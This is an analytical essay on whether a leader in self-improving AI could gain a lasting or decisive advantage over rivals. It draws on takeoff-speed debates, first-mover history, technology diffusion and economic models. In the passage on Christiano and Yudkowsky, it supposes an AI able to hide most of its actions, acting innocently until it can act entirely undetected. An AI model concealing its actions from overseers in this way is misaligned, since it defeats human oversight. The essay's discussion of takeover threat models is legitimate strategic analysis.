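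A growth spurt has a similar effect over a shorter period. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and efficiency normally doubles every six months, but at one point on the curve it doubles every month for three months. When the leader reaches that point, its lead grows from 2 times the follower's efficiency to about 11 times in three months. The lead stays there for another three months, until the follower reaches the same point, and is back to 2 times three months after that. Anyone who measured the gap during the leader's spurt would think the leader was getting steadily further ahead. If the leader were only two weeks ahead, the follower would begin its own spurt before the leader's had finished, and the lead would never exceed about 1.4 times.

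The follower might also start late but have **more chips**. In the equation for the automated loop, the number of chips, raised to the power λ, multiplies the speed of progress at every level of efficiency. If λ is 0.6, twice as many chips make the follower about 1.5 times as fast. Call this factor s. After t months, the follower has gone as far along the curve as the leader would in s × (t − 6) months, so it draws level when

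s × (t − 6) = t, or t = 6s / (s − 1)

With twice the chips, that happens about 18 months after the leader began. The shape of the curve doesn't come into the formula, so the date is the same whether growth accelerates or slows. However, a leader on the accelerating curve gets much further by any given date. To draw level by the time the leader has gained 1,024-fold, the follower needs 37% more chips if p is 1.2, 19% more if p is 1, and 9% more if p is 0.8. With less than 26% more, a follower on the accelerating curve wouldn't catch up at all until something slowed the leader down. Acceleration therefore protects a leader against slightly richer rivals but not against much richer ones. (Extra chips also let the follower run more copies of its AI, so its total research output would overtake the leader's before its efficiency did.)

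Changing the measure changes the size of the lead and sometimes whether it grows or shrinks. If we use the square root of efficiency, the lead on the accelerating curve is smaller but still grows, from 1.4 times to 2.8 times. On a logarithmic scale, such as Elo ratings or the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead is a gap in points. At 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, the gap would grow from 4.5 points to 13.5 on the accelerating curve, stay at 4.5 on the exponential one and shrink to about 1.2 on the decelerating one.

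When a measure has a ceiling, a lead can shrink if we compare scores but grow if we compare mistakes. Suppose the ceiling in the earlier example is a perfect score on a test. As the leader goes from 90% to 99%, the follower goes from 45% to 88%, so the ratio of their scores falls from 2 to 1.1. But the follower goes from making 5.5 times as many mistakes as the leader to making 12 times as many. The follower has nearly caught up for most jobs, but the leader has pulled further ahead for jobs that a single mistake would ruin, such as breaking into a well-defended network without being noticed.

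### Bostrom on lead time and takeoff time

The size of a lead depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, as well as on the shape of the growth curve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared this length with the time between competing projects. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises his argument. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The first project finishes before the second begins if the takeoff is much shorter than that, and many projects go through it together if it is much longer. AI Impacts gives his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

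Stretching or compressing the accelerating curve shows how much this matters. The follower is six months behind in every row:

| Time for the first doubling | Time for a 1,024-fold gain | Lead at that point |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 days | 3.5 months | 1,024 times |
| 6 months | 35 months | 8 times |
| 5 years | 29 years | 1.3 times |

In the top row, the leader finishes before the follower starts. An exponential curve with the same 18-day doubling time would also produce a 1,024-fold lead, because ten doublings would take six months. When the takeoff is that short, the size of the lead depends mainly on how abruptly the takeoff begins, and hardly at all on whether growth accelerates along the way.

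The shape of the curve decides the result only in the moderate case. Bostrom noted that if progress was accelerating, a second project could begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence. The middle row is an example. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slower takeoff could instead give competitors enough time to catch up, so that several powers remain.

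Bostrom asked whether the leader would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to a passage quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The leader might then form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency able to solve all the major problems of global coordination. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on the speed of takeoff and also on the spread of ideas, regulation, the chance that a government would seize the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough in front.

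The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that even this gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a sudden jump of the necessary size was conceivable but unlikely.

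By this standard, the leader in the worked example is far from world domination. Its AI is eight times as efficient as the follower's, so eight followers, each with as many chips as the leader, could together run as many AI workers as the leader. One reader objected that a project doesn't need half the world's economy if it can defeat a few armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to confiscate the project's assets than to let it take theirs.

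### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) develops the idea that the world would have time to adjust. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent system would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military capability. On this view, the first superintelligence would appear in a world that already has many systems nearly as good, some of them owned by its developer's rivals.

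Christiano made the forecast testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is much faster than Bostrom's slow takeoff. Growth would accelerate from about 19% a year, which doubles output in four years, to 100%. If a whole economy followed this path six months ahead of a rival, its lead in output would grow from 9% to 41%. Christiano's gradual takeoff is therefore compatible with premise 4. He disagrees with Bostrom about how suddenly the lead would grow and whether one small group would have it.

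Humans and chimpanzees are the best-known counterexample. Their brains are fairly similar, yet only humans build nuclear reactors, so a small improvement in design might make an enormous difference. Christiano thinks the analogy is weak because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers optimise for it at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has much less than 10% of the effect. For example, an AI able to hide 95% of what it does would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one able to hide everything could act undetected. The second system might arrive only a few hours after the first.

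The history of technology mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts searched for jumps of more than a century's progress and found that clear cases were rare. This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Many people took the gradual view to mean that no single project could get a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still put the chance of such an advantage above 30%. His argument goes roughly as follows:

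1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. New kinds of warship, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it fits into somewhere between three years and about four months.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
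4. A well-funded AI project could keep its discoveries secret for long enough to preserve its lead.

The second step restates the rule about time leads. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the time lead stays at three years, the leader is as far ahead as a 30-year lead would have put it at the old pace. The historical claim in the first step is a judgement, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. It also compares a country with its opponents as they were in the past, when they could not have seen what was coming. A real follower would know it was behind and could prepare.

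Kokotajlo later decided that he had made a serious mistake about the fourth step by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and the industry produces 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the industry starts to produce 300 ideas a year, the same 90 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secrets.

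Kokotajlo compares two developers who keep everything secret to identical cars that speed up one after the other on a ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the case in the worked example with p at 1.2. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own, and the worked example made the most favourable assumption, that all of it is. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead.

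### From a capability lead to power over rivals

Grace points out that copies of an AI could do more than the rest of humanity combined while different people and organisations controlled them, each for their own purposes. A developer that sold its best system to thousands of customers could have a very large lead in making AI but little power over anyone.

Acceleration widens the gap between the leader's AI and the follower's, but a six-month lead still lasts only six months, even if the leader keeps its AI to itself. On the accelerating curve, the leader's AI is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start by month 35, and the follower's reaches that level by month 41. If each then needs a year to turn this AI into a weapon or an industry, only the leader has the result from month 47 to month 53. To make its advantage last, the leader must use those six months to do something the follower can't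 undo when it catches up, such as disabling the follower's data centres or deploying a defence against every weapon the follower could build. It is uncertain whether a thousandfold gain in the efficiency of AI research would make either possible.

The American nuclear monopoly began with one of the largest technological jumps on record, but it lasted just over four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union got the bomb in August 1949. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack while only one side had nuclear weapons, and argues that the United States could have won automatically. That is doubtful. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Either way, the United States was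 unwilling to do what was needed to keep its monopoly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI could give the leader a more usable advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his Situational Awareness, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He imagines the twentieth century's military progress compressed into less than a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would be worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, but a six-week lead would be worth only a little over one year. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "robust military superiority", which is also a lower bar than Bostrom's. A country could win any conventional war with a rival and still be unable to dominate it if the rival could retaliate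 with nuclear weapons.

The effect of a lead also depends on who holds it. Christiano has agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubts that a company could do the same. Bostrom expected that governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor the leading projects or take them over, and large projects would be the easiest to find.

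A rival that expects to lose also has a reason to act early. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which everyone knows the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might consider something as drastic as attacking American data centres. The larger the advantage three months would bring, the stronger the temptation, and China would have to act before the American lead in capability had grown.

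## How first movers fared with earlier technologies

Premise 5 is that rivals cannot close the gap by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has. With earlier technologies they usually could, though it sometimes took decades. Companies that opened a new market often lost it to later entrants, and Britain lost the industrial lead it had built since the eighteenth century. Some leads lasted, but for fairly specific reasons.

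### The advantages of going first and of going second

A *first-mover advantage* is the benefit a company gets from entering a new market early, whether in profit, market share or survival. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the business researchers Lieberman and Montgomery traced it to three sources. The pioneer may have better technology, because it has more production experience or won the race for a patent. It may secure scarce resources that rivals also need, such as raw materials or the best sites. Its customers may also find it expensive to switch, for example if they would have to retrain staff. Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

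Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's research, wait to see which designs work, and sell to customers who already understand the product. They can also start with newer technology, while the pioneer hesitates to make its own factories obsolete. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite Edwin Mansfield's findings that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years.

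Rivals have also become quicker to enter new markets. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major new products and found that competitors took nearly 33 years on average to enter the market for those introduced at the start of the twentieth century, but 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986.

### The learning curve as a barrier to entry

Production experience could in principle keep rivals out for much longer. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) modelled competition between firms whose costs fall as they produce more, as under Wright's law. The first producer has lower costs, so it can charge less and sell more, and the extra sales give it more experience. It may sell its early output at a loss, because every unit it makes now reduces the cost of later ones.

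Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20% each time it doubles the total number of units it has made. The leader has made 8,000 units and a newcomer has made 1,000, so the newcomer's unit cost is 95% higher. The gap stays at 95% if the leader keeps selling eight times as many units as the newcomer, and grows if the leader sells more than that. But if each sells 1,000 units a month, the newcomer's unit cost is only 22% higher after seven months and 7% higher after two and a half years. The leader's cost advantage therefore grows only while its share of current sales exceeds its share of all past output.

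The advantage is also smaller if experience can't reduce some of the costs, which flattens the learning curve. Suppose each unit contains $50 of materials, and the remaining cost is $10 for the leader and $19.50 for the newcomer. The newcomer's remaining cost is still 95% higher, but its total cost is only 16% higher.

Even a steep learning curve need not produce a single winner. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1996) analyses a market in which no firm is large enough to set the price. If each firm's costs rise steeply when it tries to produce a lot at once, the firms that enter at the beginning share the market, and nobody can profitably enter later.

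The barrier is much weaker if learning leaks to rivals. Suppose each firm learns 0.3 times as much from a unit the other makes as from one of its own. The newcomer then has the equivalent of 3,400 units of experience and the leader 8,300, so the newcomer's costs are 33% higher than the leader's instead of 95%. At this rate, even a firm that has never made anything starts with costs only 47% above the leader's, however much the leader has produced.

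### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

A leakage rate of about 0.3 is realistic for at least one industry. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip. Experience matters a great deal to these firms because as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, compared with less than 10% once the maker has enough practice.

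Irwin and Klenow had quarterly sales figures for 32 firms and seven generations of chip between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred these from prices and market shares. They then estimated how much a firm learned from three kinds of output:

experience = own output + α × rivals' output in the same country + γ × output in other countries

If α and γ were both 0, firms would learn only from their own production. If both were 1, a firm would learn as much from a rival's chip as from its own.

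In chipmaking, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. On average, a firm learned 32% as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it made itself. But its rivals together made far more chips than it did, so it could gain more experience from their production than from its own. For example, a firm that had made a fifth of the world's chips would get about 26 units of experience from its rivals' production for every 20 from its own.

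Chip makers learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although some American analysts had argued that these firms shared knowledge with one another and kept it from foreigners.

The true leakage may be somewhat smaller, because these averages come from a simplified model that could overstate it. The fuller version gave very imprecise estimates. Irwin and Klenow also couldn't tell how the knowledge had spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or exchanged tips, or firms may have paid for some of the knowledge through joint ventures.

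Little of the experience from making one generation of chip carried over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found an effect that was at least marginally significant in only two of the seven generations, so a company that led in one had to learn much of the next from scratch. South Korea's Samsung was still first in several generations in a row. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that the company earned high profits at the start of each generation, before competition pushed prices down, and invested them in the next.

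### How often pioneers failed

Until the early 1990s, most research found that pioneers did very well. In the main surveys of businesses, they had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half of them led their market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that these surveys covered only surviving businesses and relied on each business's own staff to say whether it had been a pioneer. In the most widely used survey, 52% of businesses said they had been pioneers.

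Golder and Tellis instead searched old periodicals and books to find the first company to sell each product. Such sources can contradict what people remember. In the 1960s, a business magazine described the Howard Johnson's chain as the pioneer of restaurant franchising, though many people would now name McDonald's. Golder and Tellis compared the fates of the pioneers in 36 markets with those of the *early leaders*, the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

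| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | First company to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Failed | not counted | 47% | 8% |

Pioneers had an average market share of 30% in the earlier surveys and 10% in Golder and Tellis's study. About half of the difference comes from failed pioneers, which the study counted as having zero share. The surviving pioneers averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis suspect that the earlier surveys often mistook early leaders for pioneers, which would explain why the surveys' pioneers and the study's early leaders have such similar market shares.

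The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources to a market. However, the comparison is unfair to pioneers, who only had to be first to be counted. A company counted as an early leader only if it was already leading its market, so the table leaves out all the followers that never succeeded.

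The results also depend on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower, because 3M had been selling copying machines since 1950. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first to sell machines that copied onto plain paper. But almost any successful company can be called a pioneer if its market is defined narrowly enough.

Later research suggests that going first often brings a temporary advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study that allowed for the possibility that stronger companies choose to go first. It found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

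Pioneers did worst where the technology kept improving. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of the pioneers in durable goods, such as video recorders, had failed, compared with 28% in non-durable goods, such as soft drinks. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* also reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in markets where later entrants could use much better technology.

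### Britain's industrial lead

Countries have kept technological leads for longer than most companies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the industrial revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in *The World Economy* (2001), show a rise that large only if one starts in about 1500, when Britain's share was around 1%. Between 1700 and 1870, it roughly tripled:

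| Year | Britain's share of world output | United States' share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1700 | 3% | under 1% |
| 1820 | 5% | 2% |
| 1870 | 9% | 9% |
| 1913 | 8% | 19% |
| 1973 | 4% | 22% |

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. Until 1824, the law barred many skilled workers from emigrating, and until 1843 it restricted exports of machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machines largely from memory. They were running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original design.

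Copying only partly explains why Britain fell behind. The American population more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, which would have raised America's share of world output even without better technology. But output per person in Britain also went from about 30% above the American level to 7% below it.

Some British inventions helped rivals more than they helped Britain. In the late 1870s, the cousins Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist worked out how to make good steel from ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had access to much more of this ore, and by the mid-1890s it was producing more steel than Britain.

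### Catch-up growth and adoption lags

Some followers caught up much faster in the twentieth century. Forethought attributes the rapid growth of countries such as Japan and China to adopting technologies that others had already invented. In Maddison's figures, Japan's output per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two-thirds in 1973, even though the United States kept growing. Japan's output per person in 1950 matched that of the United States in the 1850s, and by 1973 it matched that of the United States in about 1961, so the lag shrank from about a century to about 12 years.

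But not every country catches up. In 2022, output per person was about $7,000 in India and about $52,000 in the United States, according to data that Forethought reproduces. Indian companies could buy or copy many of the same technologies, but a country also needs capital, skills and working institutions to make good use of them.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. This average includes many poor countries, so it greatly overstates how long a leader could expect to stay ahead of a determined and wealthy rival.

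Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how long they took to adopt new technologies, but had widened in how intensively they used them.

### The atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it.

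Espionage saved the Soviet Union much of the design work, but the country still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. The reactor that made the plutonium started running only in June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet test. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain didn't test its own until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. Building the industry seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing how the bomb worked.

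The American lead in nuclear weapons did not grow with the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one that worked on the same principle three years later.

### What made some leads last

Leads lasted longest when the leader had something that rivals couldn't easily copy or buy, and when the technology changed too slowly to make that advantage worthless. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found only one clear case of a company that owed its long dominance to being first. Its product was Crisco, a vegetable shortening that went on sale in 1911 and still led its market about 80 years later. The Bell telephone company also dominated for a long time, but only after it settled a patent dispute by agreeing to pay a rival 20% of its revenues for 17 years.

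A new generation of technology can end a profitable lead. According to research that UCLA Anderson Review describes, Europe's first mobile phone operators had larger market shares and higher profits than later entrants, but lost both advantages when 3G networks replaced 2G. Being first in the new generation doesn't always help. Lieberman and Montgomery note that companies that pioneered new machines for printing chips failed when other firms had not yet perfected the masks and chemicals the machines needed.

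Network effects do not reliably protect pioneers. In a study of 45 products, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, stronger network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival, but they helped large pioneers and those with more radical products. If customers wait to see which product will become the standard, a small pioneer may run out of money before they decide.

Followers usually needed resources as well as information. Slater could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, but a stolen bomb design was of little use without reactors. Companies that overtook pioneers often spent heavily to do it. A leader that controlled the only supply of an essential input could therefore stay ahead even after its ideas leaked.

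Rapid progress tended to shorten leads, because it gave rivals more chances to enter with something better. If the same were true of AI, the acceleration in premise 3 would count against premise 5. Samsung is the best counterexample, since it used its profits from each generation of memory chip to reach the next one first. Its engineers still had to design every new chip, while a self-improving AI would do much of the work of designing its successor.

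## Whether rivals could keep up with a self-improving leader

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias, partly about whether rivals could catch up with a self-improving AI as they had with earlier technologies. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued about it again on stage in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

### One project or a whole economy

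According to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant hours or weeks, and local meant that one AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, he noted that our ancestors' brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

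He expected the gains to stay local because AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so neither can readily use the other's ideas. In 2008, nobody sold knowledge that a programmer could plug into a new chess program. Improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to share, because a change that helps one design may not fit another. An AI that could understand and adapt another system's improvements could already do AI research, and by then the intelligence explosion would have begun. Each project would therefore keep its own improvements and any further ones they made possible.

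Hanson replied that new technologies often begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on common standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements. He distinguished an AI's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project working alone would need a long series of powerful new designs. Even 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it only about a million-fold, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

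In 2011, Hanson compared how much first movers gained from three earlier transformations. The first humans largely displaced their competitors, with whom they had little way to share technology. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over new territory, and the other half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The places that industrialised first gained some advantage but needed a larger economy around them. First movers captured a smaller share of the gains when others could copy or trade with them, although three cases can't establish a rule.

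Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions that now look wrong. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Developers have since made enormous progress by training large networks on huge amounts of text. Most of them use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and a model can learn from another model's answers through distillation. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of exchange to be very difficult. So far, improvements have spread more as Hanson predicted. But Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about AI that does its own research, and no developer has fully automated AI research yet.

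### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought has asked whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, without attacking anyone. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more workers. As in Kremer's simplest population model, its growth rate would then be proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. If two countries start on the same day and one has eight times the output of the other, the smaller economy will have grown by only 13% by the time the larger has grown tenfold. The larger economy will then be 71 times as big. With ordinary exponential growth, it would still be eight times as big. A country could therefore pull away because it was larger, even if its rivals got the same AI at the same time.

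Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow the other 75% if those countries traded with one another. The leader would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could give the United States that much, because a rise as large as Britain's, which took more than three centuries, would bring its share to about 70%. A group of countries is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

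No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and if its economy could double in weeks, it would soon recover. It might also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually. But the losses may not be equal. If the leader's output fell to a fifth and everyone else's to a third, its share would drop from 60% to 47%, and it could no longer outgrow the others.

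Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can copy it. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of one that the leader sells. Sometimes an announcement is enough. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, which made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

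Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. Advanced AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. If several American companies competed to sell this help, German companies might keep most of the gains. To stop the technology from spreading, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer.

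A group that trades only within itself to outgrow everyone else also sets a precedent that could split the group. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and that a government could prevent part of its own country from breaking away.

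It tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. It considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it. Premise 5 would then be true because of a political decision, since the speed of AI progress alone would not be enough.

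Even a country that succeeded would eventually run out of better technology to discover, which would let others catch up. Forethought suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have a far larger economy. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources, especially if its rivals expected it to try.

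### Leaks from an automated laboratory

Kokotajlo thinks it would be much easier to stop the diffusion of a self-improving leader's technology than that of earlier technologies. Until now, technology has spread at a human pace, as when engineers spend months taking apart a rival's product to learn how to make it. If the leader advanced at 100 times the usual speed, a copy that took people three months to make would be the equivalent of 25 years out of date when they finished.

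Leaks should also become rarer. An AI company's employees can change jobs, take bribes or talk too freely. If AI did all the research, there might be no people who understood the latest methods, and no human spy could get a job in the laboratory. The developer could control what its AIs sent out, and better AI should help it keep hackers out.

Kokotajlo's comparison assumes that people do the copying. Suppose the followers have older AI that makes them 20 times as fast as people. The three-month job then takes less than five days, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as once took about 15 months. How far behind the followers stay depends on how good their own AI is. If it is only slightly worse than the leader's, copying speeds up almost as much as invention does. Followers also have the advantage of knowing that something is possible, and they may have an example to study.

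Automation also makes a single leak more damaging, since a thief who copied the AI would get the whole research workforce. A leader could protect the AI by never letting outsiders use it, but would then give up revenue that could pay for more chips.

### Loops that one company can run alone

A leader can keep its improvements secret more easily if it doesn't need anyone's help to make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could improve AI.

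In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and other software. A developer can do all of this with its own chips and its own records of how its staff work. The main delay is training a new model, which takes roughly three months. Some improvements to existing models take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as ASML, NVIDIA (which designs AI chips) and TSMC (which manufactures them). Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of specialists who learned it from other specialists and don't work for AI developers. Introducing a new process into a factory takes months, and making as many new chips as already exist takes perhaps a year.

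The chip production loop also needs robots to mine the materials, build the factories and run them. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally production. If the software loop isn't strong enough to accelerate by itself, adding the others might make it so. They give these very rough estimates, which ignore obstacles such as regulation:

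| Loops involved | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible improvement before physical limits | Who would control it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Software | Months | 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, perhaps one company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | Also chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
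| All three | Years | 90% | 10²³-fold | Also mining, energy and construction companies in many countries, including China |

The loop that one company could keep to itself is therefore the least likely to accelerate, but it is also the fastest. If it did accelerate, the company might get very far ahead before it needed anyone else. Even so, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within days very unlikely, because training takes time and chips are limited. For the same reasons, Yudkowsky's timescale of hours or weeks now looks much too short.

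In one scenario, the software explosion slows down after improving AI about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. The leader would then have to share its gains with suppliers. A company like ASML, which has no close competitor, could demand a high price or wait a few months and work with the follower instead. The follower could also use the delay to complete its own software explosion.

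Forethought considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would have to control almost all advanced AI and then build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else has before a rival caught up. The government would also have to let this happen. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it nine months before a rival caught up, that capital would have to double every month to exceed this total, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that capital would double about once a year when AI first matched people at all kinds of work. It later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because a software explosion would make the AI much better by the time the company started building.

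### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the opposing effects of diffusion and self-improvement. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which feedback keeps widening the gap between two economies until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

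- T, the technology gap, measures how much better the leader's technology is.
- D, the deployment gap, measures how much more widely the leader puts AI to work.
- H, the hardware gap, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the two economies are level. If the leader's technology is twice as good, T is about 0.69. Once any initial head start is over, the gaps change according to three equations, written here with simpler letters than in the report:

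yearly change in T = a × T + b × D

yearly change in D = c × T − d × D − bottleneck

yearly change in H = m × Y − n × H

The leader learns from using AI (b), and better technology leads it to use more AI (c). Y is the income gap, which grows with the other gaps, and m measures how much of the extra income goes into hardware. The terms with d and n narrow the gaps between the follower and the leader. When D exceeds H, the bottleneck slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI its hardware can run.

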